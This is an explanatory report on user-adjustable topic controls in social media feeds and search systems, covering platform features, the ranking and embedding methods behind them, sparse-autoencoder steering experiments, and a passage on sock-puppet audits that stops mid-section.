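# Named concept controls in search and recommendation systems: who should be able to adjust them

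## What is a named concept control, and where can people already use one?

A named concept control is a setting with a human-readable label that raises or lowers the weight of one concept in what a search or recommendation system shows. For example, an Instagram user can open a panel, type "running" and ask for more of it. Search systems return items, such as web pages or products, in response to a query. Recommendation systems pick items without a query, and they now fill much of the main feed on the large social media apps.

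For years people shaped their feeds mostly by choosing whom to follow. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described how that changed in a June 2026 essay, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reprints. TikTok built its main feed on recommendations from the start. YouTube switched to them in 2016, and X and Threads (Meta's text-based rival to X) followed in 2023. Instagram put recommendations at the end of its feed in 2020 and mixed them into it a year later. Mosseri wrote that following accounts had once given people real control but "quietly stopped working". He was promoting Instagram's replacement for it, but the problem is real.

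### From a pool of millions to a ranked list

Most large systems work in two stages: a cheap first pass over everything, then a careful second pass over what is left.

The first pass relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers a model uses to represent a query, document, item or person, with similar things getting similar numbers. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023) describes a common way to produce them, the "two tower" design. One neural network turns information about the user into an embedding, and a second does the same for each item. Engineers train the two networks together so that the similarity between a user's embedding and an item's predicts engagement, such as a like.

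The usual measure of similarity is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a running video's is (0.8, 0.2) and a cooking video's is (0.1, 0.9). The running video scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the cooking video 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the system selects the running video first. Real embeddings have far more entries, and those entries have no names.

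Because the two networks run separately, a company can compute every item's embedding in advance and store it. When someone opens the app, the platform only has to compute the user's embedding and search for the nearest items, as ByteByteGo's *How to Fight Clickbait* explains. LinkedIn's feed has a few milliseconds to pull 2,000 candidates out of hundreds of millions, according to *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025). Eligibility rules, such as the language and geography rules mentioned in Meta's *SilverTorch* (2026), also apply at this stage.

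The second pass scores the remaining items and ranks them. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company calls a system card, describes scores that predict behaviour, such as how likely the person is to open a reel (a short video) in full screen, click through to the author's profile or scroll on to the next post. Posts with a higher predicted value appear higher in the feed.

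Search works in much the same way, except that the query supplies most of the information a feed has to take from the user's history. Older search engines matched words. In ByteByteGo's example, an embedding can also link "electrical engineer" to posts about grid optimisation that never use the phrase. Many systems now combine keyword and embedding retrieval, including the search tool described in Meta's *Modernizing the Facebook Groups Search to Unlock the Power of Community Knowledge* (2026). Meta plans to add large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, to the ranking stage.

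All of this depends on the signals the system has, which can be implicit or explicit. The system infers implicit signals from behaviour. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* lists many of them, including viewing time over periods ranging from the past six hours to the past 84 days. People give explicit signals directly, through a setting or a tap on "Not Interested".

Implicit signals such as watch time are plentiful and can be powerful. *Teachable Agents for End-User Empowerment in Personalized Feed Curation* describes an investigation in which watch time alone sent automated test accounts into narrow streams of specialised content. But these signals are also ambiguous, because viewing time does not distinguish enjoyment from fear, or from checking whether a claim is true. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the case of someone who reads about a serious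 illness for two weeks because a friend is having tests. The feed may keep showing content about the illness after the tests come back clear.

### What separates a named control from its neighbours

A named concept control adds an explicit signal about a concept, rather than about a post or an account. The simplest way to picture it is as an extra term in the score:

new score = old score + w × match(concept, item)

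"Match" is how strongly the item fits the concept, and w is the user's setting, which is positive for more of the concept and negative for less. The running video above has a score of 0.74. If it matches "running" at 0.9 and the user sets w to −0.7, its new score is 0.74 − 0.63 = 0.11, and the cooking video ranks above it. This formula is a sketch, since the companies do not publish theirs. A real control could just as well act on the first pass, by fetching extra candidates close to the concept.

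Three older tools look similar, and the differences matter for what each can do.

A keyword filter removes posts that contain a listed word. In Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's settings as of March 2026, the example is a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "meat", "steak" or "carnivore diet" in the caption. A photograph of a steak with no caption still gets through. The filter also can't be set to show more of a topic, or only somewhat less. TikTok's Smart Keyword Filters, introduced in 2025, are closer to a concept control because they extend a blocked word to related ones.

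A "Not Interested" button applies to one post, and the system has to infer whether the person objected to the subject, the author, the tone or the repetition. According to Instagram's system card, a tap removes that author's posts from the recommendations and the system tries to demote similar content. The user never sees in words what the system estimates to be similar. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that the button was the most effective explicit signal tested on TikTok, although unwanted topics often came back once the accounts stopped using it.

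A chronological feed turns off ranking entirely, while a named control leaves it running and changes one part of it. Instagram's chronological "Following" view shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, which doesn't help someone who wants less news and more pottery. Most of the political attention has gone to turning ranking off. Australia's government published a draft online safety bill on September 8, 2026, and much of the coverage presented it as a way to turn off "the algorithm". Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) point out in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix* that the draft required only unspecified "user empowerment tools". Parliament passed the law in November with an algorithm feature in it, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026).

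A few controls that fit this definition are older than the current wave. Meta's list includes a setting for whether the system recommends political content, and another for how much sensitive content, such as nudity or graphic images, a person is willing to see. Both have a label and change what the system recommends, but users can't choose the concepts. Meta picked the two categories and wrote the definitions.

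### Three possible holders

The arithmetic above is the same no matter who sets w. Once a system can measure how well an item or a person matches "running", three parties could use that measurement.

The user is the person who sees the results. The operator is the company that runs the system, and it can raise or lower a concept for everyone, or for some people, without telling them. A third party is an outsider that uses the system to reach or find people. For example, an advertiser may pay to reach people whom the platform associates with running, or a police force may search a database for people who match a description.

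The same data can serve more than one holder at once. Meta (2025) announced in October that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise both the posts and the adverts they see. A conversation with the chatbot about hiking can therefore shape a user's feed for their own benefit and their adverts for the benefit of a company that sells boots.

A user may also have only partial control. When a user moves a slider, the operator has usually already decided which concepts are offered, which posts count as examples of each, and how far the slider can change the ranking. Every user control described below is shared with the operator in this way.

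### Controls in use at the end of 2026

TikTok was the first large platform to offer a general set of topic settings. It launched Manage Topics in 2024, according to *Social media's next evolution* (2026), a TechCrunch article. In the app's settings, users get a slider for each of a fixed list of broad topics, such as "Creative arts", to adjust their main "For You" feed. They cannot add topics, so someone with a narrower interest has to adjust the whole category.

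Instagram's Your Algorithm does not use a fixed list. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025) reports that Instagram began testing it with a small group in October 2025. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) records the later rollout. The feature reached Reels, the short-video tab, in the United States on December 10, 2025. It reached Explore, the page for discovering new accounts, on April 15, 2026, by which time it was available worldwide in English. It reached the main feed on June 10, 2026.

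Instagram's panel opens with an AI-generated summary of the topics it infers the user cares about. The user can remove any of them or type in others to see more or less of, and changes made in one part of the app apply throughout it. Posts shown because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running", which the user can tap to see more or to change the setting. The label is useful because it links each post to the setting behind it.

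People cannot use Instagram's control to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, as Bell noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). Mosseri promises in his essay that people will be able to ask for particular people, "moods or vibes" and types of content. By the end of June Instagram was testing further options, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Tests 'Real Time' Algorithm Customization* (2026).

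Threads puts a time limit on each request. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the first version on February 11, 2026. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and the feed adjusts for three days. The limit suits Meta's examples, a live basketball game and a television series the user has not caught up on, but it is a nuisance for a lasting interest because the user has to ask again every three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* (2026) adds that the feature launched in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, and that reposting another person's request applies it to the user's own feed.

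Public requests don't work well for subjects a person would rather not announce. In June Meta added Your Algo, which keeps the request private and lets the user choose whether it lasts one, three or seven days, according to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026). Interaksyon's *Meta's Threads reaches 500 million monthly users, rolls out new features* (2026) lists the same four countries plus Canada.

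Facebook's version arrived on October 13, 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that it builds on an earlier Facebook tool and covers both the main feed and Reels. People can add or remove topics, or describe what they want in a chatbot prompt. When someone taps the old "Interested" or "Not interested" button, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked and let them answer in their own words. This turns a vague signal about one post into a named request, so Facebook no longer has to guess what the person objected to.

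Other services offer less, or something different in kind:

- X had no equivalent of Threads' private topic control in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Threads hits 500 million users, and adds a feed control*.
- Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, lets people choose among algorithms that outsiders have built, as Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* notes. This hands over more than a slider does, but the user swaps one whole feed for another.
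- Pinterest lets people switch off individual interests that it has inferred for their home feed, which is a named control with two positions.
- Spotify's long-standing tool works on items: a listener can exclude a playlist from the profile behind their recommendations.
- YouTube's long-standing tools likewise act on a single video or channel.
- Among search companies, the closest examples are in news feeds rather than in search results. The National (2026) describes options to follow chosen sources in Google's Discover and Microsoft's MSN. A source is not a concept, and in web search itself the query still does the job of naming one.

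The broadest survey of such tools is by Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania. Moy examined the five platforms most popular with American teenagers (YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook) for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026) reports that Moy found nine common types of control, each available only on certain platforms, and judges them quite limited. The nine include controls other than named concept controls, so not all of them turn a topic up or down.

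### What the companies disclose about the machinery

Moy also found that "there is little understanding of how these platforms label content". The company documents support this, though they include some information about labeling.

Mosseri's essay is the most informative. Instagram's ranking models have long stored content as embeddings, which Mosseri compares to coordinates on a map. A photograph of an actor's outfit sits near a video by the actor's stylist, and both sit near the topic "men's fashion". Until recently the system held these positions only as numbers. In Mosseri's account, the ranking model still groups the posts, but an LLM can now describe each group in ordinary language.

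In January 2026 X released the code behind its main feed. The newsletter Machine learning at scale describes a pipeline that drops hand-built features and works directly from stored embeddings. A system like that has no entry for "running" that anyone could turn up, so a company that wants to offer a named control has to create the named concept first.

Meta has disclosed much less about how a typed request changes the ranking. For Facebook, Meta says that LLMs interpret what people write and that the system combines it with existing signals such as viewing behaviour. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026) notes that the announcement contains no weighting formula and no schedule by country. For Dear Algo, PPC Land found no account of how a request is weighed against other signals, what happens when two requests conflict, or whether requests feed into advertising profiles. This leaves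 open Trattner's main question of which signal takes priority when someone asks for less of a topic and then lingers on a post about it.

Meta's system cards do not provide the missing information. The card for Instagram's recommended posts is dated June 29, 2026, nearly three weeks after Your Algorithm reached the main feed, but it does not list Your Algorithm among the ways to customise what people see. The card for Threads dates from March 2025, eleven months before Dear Algo.

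None of these documents mentions sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an embedding as a few active features out of many. Researchers can use them to look for directions inside a model that respond to a recognisable concept. A control built on this method would adjust the model's internal representation of a concept such as "running". As of December 2026, no known public document shows a platform exposing sparse-autoencoder features to its users. Mosseri describes labels for clusters of posts, and the Facebook announcement describes LLMs that interpret requests. Neither description rules out the internal use of such features, and companies rarely publish that level of detail.

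## How does a feature inside a model become a named control?

The formula in the previous section, new score = old score + w × match(concept, item), assumes the system can measure how well an item matches "running". Measuring this is the hard part because the entries of an embedding have no names.

An operator can create a named control in four ways. It can tag the items and adjust the ranking by tag. It can collect examples of a concept and find the direction in the embeddings that the examples share. It can break the embeddings into features and then look for names for them. Or it can pass the user's typed request to a language model. The methods differ in who chooses the concepts and in how closely the control's effect matches its label.

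### Re-weighting tagged items after ranking

The simplest approach leaves the model unchanged. The system ranks items as usual, then adds a bonus or a penalty to every item that carries a given tag. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) describes several research interfaces that adjust the model's results in this later step, including one that let music listeners change properties such as danceability.

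This kind of control is easy to check, because anyone can read the tags. But it can only reorder the items that the first pass has already fetched. If a user asks for musicals and there are none among those items, the bonus has no effect.

The method also needs people to tag the items, and tags are scarce. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) used data from MovieLens, a film-rating service whose 138,000 users had given 20 million ratings but had applied tags only 465,000 times. They had used more than 30,000 different tags, but over 28,000 of those appeared on fewer than ten films each, so a slider for one of them would affect almost no films.

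### Learning a direction from labelled examples

Göpfert and colleagues get more out of the same tags with a concept activation vector, which is a direction in embedding space that stands for a concept. They first train an ordinary recommender on ratings alone, so that every user and every film has an embedding. Then they pick a tag such as "funny". The positive examples are films that users tagged as funny, and the negative examples are films that the same users tagged with other words. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups, and its weights form a list of numbers as long as the film embeddings. That list is the concept activation vector. A film's degree of funniness is the dot product of the two:

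match(funny, film) = vector for "funny" · embedding of the film

Every film gets a score this way, even if nobody has ever tagged it, which solves much of the scarcity problem.

The system can then act on a request for "more funny" by adding w times the vector to the user's embedding. Because the dot product is additive, this changes every film's score by exactly w × match. The formula is the same as in the previous section, but the change now happens early enough to affect which films the first pass fetches.

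On 164 frequently used MovieLens tags, the better versions of this method correctly ordered about 80% of film pairs in which the same user had applied the tag to one film but not the other. Comparing films within a single user's tags helps because people have different thresholds for applying a tag. Two viewers may agree that one film is more violent than another but disagree about whether either deserves the tag "violent".

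A harder problem is that people can mean different things by the same word. For example, "funny" can mean slapstick to one person and dry political satire to another. To handle this, Göpfert and colleagues split the taggers into groups and learn a separate direction for each group. They then move each person to the group whose direction best fits that person's tags, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. To test the method, they merged the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into one artificial "funny" tag. A single direction ordered 70.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 87.4% for separate directions.

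A similar gap appeared with human raters. A hundred people made about 250,000 comparisons of films on 60 attributes. The correlation between the learned directions and the raters' answers was 0.52 with one direction per attribute and 0.67 with several. The method identified about four senses per attribute on average. Some of the improvement may come from matching each rater to whichever sense best fitted their answers. Even so, a single slider marked "funny" probably moves many people's results in a direction they did not intend.

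The researchers also added a tag that they expected to fail: whether a film came out in an odd-numbered year. No version of the method found a good direction for it. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 59%, and guessing gives 50%. The recommender had learned what predicts taste, which doesn't include whether a release year is odd or even. The method therefore works for concepts that already influence what people choose. To add a control for any other concept, an operator would have to give the model new information.

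### Splitting embeddings into features with a sparse autoencoder

People can name a concept first and then find a direction for it in the model's activations, as with a concept activation vector, or they can use a sparse autoencoder to find many directions and name them later.

A sparse autoencoder is needed because single entries of an embedding rarely mean anything. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that each concept is spread over many entries and each entry contributes to many concepts. This works because only a few of the possible concepts apply to any one text. The autoencoder uses the same fact to separate the concepts, rewriting the embedding as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero.

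The common TopK version has two equations. The encoder turns an embedding x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate embedding x̂:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc is a table of numbers with one row per feature, so multiplying it by the embedding gives each feature a raw score. The terms b_enc and b_dec are fixed offsets. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in embedding space, the same kind of object as a concept activation vector. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength in the code.

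During training, the network adjusts both tables to make x̂ as close as possible to x, usually by minimising the squared difference. It is given no labels such as "noir" or "musical". In one of their main experiments, Spišák and colleagues expanded user embeddings of 1,024 numbers into 8,192 features and allowed 16 to be active at a time. The recommender that produced those embeddings was trained only on which films people liked, not on descriptions of the films.

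Researchers name the features in a separate step, and their methods differ. Spišák and colleagues passed each film through the network on its own and recorded which features it activated. They combined these records with the tags that MovieLens users had given each film to produce a table that scored every feature against every tag. They could use the table to choose a feature for a tag in two ways, and the choice between them mattered. One was to take the feature whose activity was most unique to the tag, and the other was to take the feature most representative of it.

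O'Neill and colleagues used language models instead. They trained autoencoders on about 425,000 abstracts of papers in astronomy and machine learning. For each feature, one language model read the five abstracts that activated it most strongly, along with some that did not activate it, and wrote a label. A second model used the label to estimate whether the feature would activate on each of six sample abstracts. The median correlation between these estimates and whether the feature actually activated was 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy, depending on the size of the autoencoder, but 0.65 to 0.71 in machine learning.

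### The steering formula, with a worked example

Once a feature has a name, Spišák and colleagues steer with a simple mixture:

steered code = (1 − α) × normalised user code + α × chosen feature

Normalising means dividing the user's code by the sum of its entries, so that they add up to 1. The "chosen feature" is a code with a 1 in that feature's position and zeros everywhere else. The setting α runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which erases the user's profile. The decoder then turns the steered code into recommendations.

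Suppose a user's normalised code is noir 0.5, musical 0.3 and love story 0.2 (the numbers are invented). In a simplified model, each film has a weight for each feature, and its score is the sum of code × weight. A noir film with weights of 1 for noir and 0.1 for musical scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53. A children's film with weights of 2 for children and 0.4 for musical scores only 0 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, because "children" is not in the user's code.

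Now boost "children" with α = 0.2. The user's existing entries shrink to noir 0.4, musical 0.24 and love story 0.16, and "children" enters at 0.2. The noir film falls to 0.42 and the children's film rises to 0.4 + 0.10 = 0.50. The order reverses at α of about 0.17:

| α | Noir film | Children's film |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

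The user's old profile still affects the ranking. Another children's film with the same weight of 2 on "children" but no musical numbers would score 0.40 at α = 0.2 and rank behind the noir film. The children's film with songs ranks first because this user likes musicals.

Dividing every steered score by (1 − α) leaves the order unchanged and gives old score + α/(1 − α) × match. In this simplified case, that is the formula from the previous section with w = α/(1 − α), which is about 0.2 at the point where the films swap places. O'Neill and colleagues similarly observe that, in search, changing a feature and decoding is equivalent to adding a scaled copy of its direction to the embedding. So the autoencoder mainly contributes a large stock of directions that someone can name, while the arithmetic of turning one up stays much the same. This equivalence no longer holds when the recommender's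 own decoder is a more complicated network.

Spišák and colleagues give two examples of who might set α. A user turns up "love story" for a romantic evening, and an editor boosts "David Lynch" for people who have never watched a Lynch film. The operator can also use features it would have little reason to show users. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) steers features to reduce a recommender's bias towards popular items. Features may also track traits such as gender, for example in a fashion recommender.

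### What steering did in tests

A sparse autoencoder loses some information even before anyone adjusts a feature. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) measured this loss in a search system in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which gives each query a score of 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, then averages the scores. On MS MARCO, a standard collection of 8.8 million passages, the original embeddings scored 0.3605. Embeddings rebuilt from 128 active features scored 0.3455, and those rebuilt from 32 scored 0.2984.

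Other studies found similar losses in ranking quality. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) applied the method to a different search model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) applied it to recommenders that predict the next item from a person's history, read in order. The table shows how much of the original ranking quality remained on each study's main ranking measure.

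| Study | System | Kept with more active features | Kept with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Search | 96% (128 features) | 83% (32) |
| Park and colleagues | Search | 90% (128) | 80% (32) |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | Film recommendation | 98% (about 102) | 87% (about 9) |
| Spišák and colleagues | Film recommendation | 94% (32) | 87% (8) |

Spišák and colleagues also measured recall, the share of a person's hidden past choices that appear among the top 20 recommendations, and kept about 95% of it with 32 active features.

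Allowing an autoencoder more active features can make the features harder to name. Park and colleagues collected nine passages that strongly activated a feature, added a random tenth, and asked a language model to spot the intruder. It succeeded 86% of the time when the autoencoder used 32 active features and 76% when it used 128. More active features also help preserve search quality, so an operator has to choose between better search and clearer labels.

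Kang and colleagues steered searches for queries with two reasonable interpretations. For "What is the primary focus of a university education?", boosting a feature labelled "employment, salary, wages, jobs, bonuses" raised the number of job-related passages among the top five from two to three. Boosting a feature about learning and improvement raised the number of passages on that theme from three to five. These are a few chosen examples, and steering did not always work. With a second embedding model, boosting "energy, transformation, healing, vitality, balance" for a question about rehabilitation therapy left the number of passages on that theme at zero. In the same test, boosting a feature about time and duration raised its count from zero to five.

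In a larger test, the researchers boosted the relevant features in the documents themselves, using the correct answers to decide which documents and features to boost. The reciprocal rank eventually reached a perfect 1.0. This confirms that features influence the ranking, but a searcher who doesn't already know the answer can't do the same thing.

O'Neill and colleagues compared steering with rewriting the query. For samples of 50 real literature queries in each field, they turned one random feature down and another up. A language model then looked at the results before and after and picked from five options which feature had changed. When steering and rewriting stayed equally close to the original query, the model identified the change about 20% more accurately after steering. The advantage was smaller for groups of related features, where steering beat rewriting only when turning a group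 down. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates the technique on another text model, E5.

Spišák and colleagues steered recommendations for a person who liked classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir, with α set to 0.15. Boosting "children" brought in *Toy Story*. Boosting "love story" brought in *Titanic* and also promoted *The Sound of Music* and *Casablanca*, which suit the person's existing tastes.

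They then tested steering across many users and two recommenders. On ELSA, a simple linear model, mild steering worked with both ways of matching tags to features, and the "representative" feature gave the better trade-off between relevance and control. On MultVAE, a deeper network, boosting the representative feature failed completely because many tags matched the same features. Switching to the "unique" feature helped, but the results were still worse than ELSA's.

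Before the steering test, MultVAE looked better than ELSA because, by one of the researchers' measures, its features responded to tags more selectively. An operator that judged controls by that measure would have picked the model that steered worse. Operators can reliably check a control only by moving the slider and looking at the output.

Klenitskiy and colleagues set each of five features to values from −10 to 10 and measured the genres in each user's top ten recommendations. For all five, the share of the matching genre rose steadily with the feature's value. For one user whose list was mostly action films and thrillers, setting the science-fiction feature to 2 added several science-fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them. In most cases, values between −2 and 2 reduced accuracy and the variety of films recommended by less than 10% each. Beyond 5 in either direction,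 the recommendations could get much worse. A sensible slider would need upper and lower limits, which the operator would choose.

They also compared their features with a classifier trained directly on genre labels, which is close to the method of Göpfert and colleagues. The classifier matched the genres much better, with an average correlation of 0.7 against 0.44. Yet the two steered about equally well for science fiction, action and fantasy, while the classifier did better for children's films and the autoencoder for the rare genre of westerns. If an operator already knows which concepts it wants to offer and has labelled examples, the autoencoder may add little. It is more useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to label, such as Japanese anime, which one feature responded to while mostly ignoring other animation.

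### Letting a language model interpret the request

All of these methods give the user a list of names that someone else has prepared, whereas a language model can accept whatever the user types. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) explains that ordinary feeds need extra machinery to accept typed requests because a typical ranking model uses only the item, the person's past behaviour and the current context.

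CTRL-Rec is the method closest to the formula used so far. *Give Users the Wheel* (2026) describes it as using one language model to compute a representation of the request and another to compute a representation of each item's features. According to *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026), the system then uses the effect of the request as a signal on top of the engagement score, so the language models supply the "match" term. As alternatives, the same paper describes TEARS, which summarises a person's preferences in a text that the person can edit, and Mender, which feeds a written preference directly into the model that retrieves items.

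*Give Users the Wheel* argues that CTRL-Rec is too limited because it works only with a simple type of recommender that compares one user embedding with one item embedding. Using a language model for the whole job is slow, and language models struggle to learn the patterns in who likes what that make recommenders accurate. The paper's design keeps a conventional recommender that reads the person's history in order, and adds a separate component that blends in the typed prompt.

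Meta has put a version of this route into production. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that covers four surfaces on Instagram and Facebook and gives each person a list of interests in ordinary language, which they can inspect and correct. The system links each inferred interest to the events in the person's history that support it. An interest that the user has just typed in may have no such history, so the system initially fetches candidates for it by topic. At least at first, then, a new request brings fresh posts into the first pass, which partly answers the question that Meta's public announcements left open.

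Users rated about 88.5% of the interests they were shown as accurate. In an offline benchmark, Meta's specialised model scored 0.397 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of its listed interests are right with how many of the true ones it finds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.363 and Meta's previous system 0.191. These numbers suggest that the lists are useful and improving. But they measure how well the system describes people, which does not guarantee that editing the description will change the feed as expected. *SteerEval* (2026), a framework for testing whether such edits work, points out that earlier work on written profiles had largely assumed they would.

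Typed requests give users the most freedom to name a concept but probably the least ability to check how the system applies it. With tags, a person could in principle look up every item marked "musical". When someone types "less stressful news", a model decides which stories are stressful, and the user sees only the resulting feed. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other risks, including ambiguous requests, results that depend on exact wording, misuse, and instability as the user and system keep adapting to each other.

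### Why a label can mislead

Sparse autoencoders offer more ways to check a label, and researchers who have checked have found several kinds of error.

Kang and colleagues looked at which features fired on a passage about the hourly fees of divorce lawyers. The first few had sensible labels about costs, time and the law, but the fourth was labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". The feature seems to respond to the word "court" in both senses, or to things near it, so a user who turned up "tennis" could get legal advice. A similar feature, labelled "tennis, courts, justices, championships", fired on a query about the best wide receiver in the history of the NFL, the American football league.

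Another feature that fired on the football query had a stranger label, "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron". These look like technical terms from the labelling process. Kang and colleagues used an automatic tool to find the words that activate each feature, then used a small language model to interpret the tool's output. The language model probably described the format of that output instead of the feature's meaning.

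A second weakness of model-written labels is that they are based on only a few examples. O'Neill and colleagues gave their model the five abstracts with the strongest activation, and they acknowledge that this can miss patterns elsewhere in the range. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that strong activation of a genre feature usually signals the genre, while weak activation is much less reliable. A label can therefore be accurate for the items that activate a feature most strongly but poor for the many that activate it slightly.

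Feature splitting is a different problem. When researchers make an autoencoder larger, a broad feature tends to break into several narrower ones. Klenitskiy and colleagues found a feature for the *Star Wars* series, but also separate features for Episode I and Episode IV, each of which was inactive on the other's film. Splitting could also explain their results for broad genres. The feature that best matched "Crime" was active on only 34% of crime films, compared with 89% for the best "Horror" feature. If an operator labeled that feature "Crime", a user who turned it down would still see many crime films. When the researchers set the science-fiction feature to zero for one user, only some of the science-fiction films disappeared from the user's list. They all disappeared when the researchers set the feature to −2, a value that never occurs naturally.

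A related fault, known as absorption, makes a feature miss some of the cases it should cover. The training rule rewards codes with few active features. If one feature means "*Star Wars*" and another means "science fiction", the network can activate fewer features by letting the first stand for both. The science-fiction feature then doesn't fire on *Star Wars* films, though it fires correctly on nearly all other science fiction. This is hard to notice because the examples where the feature fires all look fine. To catch it, someone has to check for cases where the feature should have fired and didn't.

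Features can also merge things that merely occur together. In Spišák and colleagues' film model, a single feature was the best match for the tags "ralph fiennes", "anthony hopkins", "edward norton", "fbi" and "hannibal lecter", which are linked by the series of films about Hannibal Lecter, a fictional cannibal and serial killer. The label "hannibal lecter" fits the feature well, while "edward norton" would be true only in a narrow sense, and a fan of the actor who turned it up would get unexpected recommendations.

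Park and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of labels. They gave human annotators a passage's labels, with the strength of each feature, and asked them to find the passage among ten. The annotators were right 94% of the time. They could also predict, more than 90% of the time, which of two passages the search model would rank higher. So a set of labels can describe a passage well. A person can identify a text about divorce fees from "cost", "time" and "law" even though the list also mentions Wimbledon. But a slider uses one label at a time, so the other labels can't compensate for its mistakes.

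### What these tests leave open about real users

Almost all of the evidence on steering comes from stored data, where recall and similar scores count a recommendation as good if the person chose that film in the past. But someone who moves a slider often wants something different from their past choices. If a person who has watched only thrillers asks for comedies and gets good ones, the score falls. In Klenitskiy and colleagues' safe range of −2 to 2, "safe" therefore means close to old habits, so the range may be too cautious for a user who wants a real change.

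Researchers have tried to get around this by simulating what people want. Spišák and colleagues looked at the films they had hidden for each user, found the tag that most distinguished those films from the rest of the user's history, and steered towards it. Göpfert and colleagues wrote a program that simulated a viewer with fixed preferences and a fixed understanding of each word, and generated requests for films that were "more funny" or "less violent". These are reasonable substitutes, but simulated viewers don't misread labels, change their minds or soon stop using the setting, as real people might.

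The tests also examine only one part of the system in isolation. In a live feed, the second pass could undo the change, which again raises Trattner's question of whether a request or later behaviour takes priority. Even within the part they tested, Kang and colleagues describe the relationship between features and search results as correlational, and say that changing a feature will not always have the intended effect.

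Finally, films are an easy test case because they have established genres, famous directors and years of tagging by enthusiasts. Spišák and colleagues found that the tags with the most distinctive features were names such as "james bond" and "quentin tarantino". In two of their three models, the tag with the least distinctive feature was "boring". That is a bad sign for the "moods or vibes" that Instagram's head has promised users will be able to ask for, since those are much closer to "boring" than to "james bond".

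## Do the controls on live platforms change what people see?

The steering tests in the previous section ran on stored data, in systems the researchers fully controlled. Outsiders can't see the ranking models on TikTok or YouTube, so they can only act as users and record what the platform shows them. Studies that did this for older controls, such as the "Not Interested" button, found that the controls change feeds, though the size of the change varied widely between studies. Nobody appears to have tested the newer topic controls, such as Instagram's Your Algorithm, this way yet.

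### How a sock-puppet audit works

An audit of this kind feeds chosen inputs into a system and compares the outputs. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes two main types. Crowdsourced audits use inputs from volunteers, and sock-puppet audits use inputs from accounts that researchers control.

In a typical sock-puppet audit, researchers open new accounts and give each one a script, such as "watch every cooking video to the end and skip everything else". A program records each video that appears in the accounts' feeds. The researchers label the videos by topic and compare the share of cooking videos in the cooking accounts with the share in accounts that followed a different script at the same time.

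Platforms personalise by location, which can distort the comparison, so *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) routed its accounts through 100 residential internet addresses in the United States and matched their language and time zone. Measuring a feed can also change it. TikTok videos play automatically, so an account that scrolls through its feed just to count cooking videos also sends signals about what it watched. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) avoided this by collecting recommendations for its 25 scripted accounts without registering a view.

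Chance is harder to deal with. Two accounts that behave identically still see different videos, because the systems include some randomness.

### Copying an account to make a fair comparison

Suppose an account has watched many cooking videos and then starts tapping "Not Interested" on each new one. If cooking videos become rarer, the button may be responsible, or the feed may have been going to show fewer of them anyway. A fair test needs a second account with the same history that doesn't tap the button.

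Kaplan and colleagues found a way to copy a TikTok account's viewing history to new accounts. They ran the app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages it sent to TikTok's servers as an account watched and skipped videos. They then rewrote those messages to look as if they came from a new account and sent them again, so the new account didn't have to play any videos. They could make several copies and treat each one differently.

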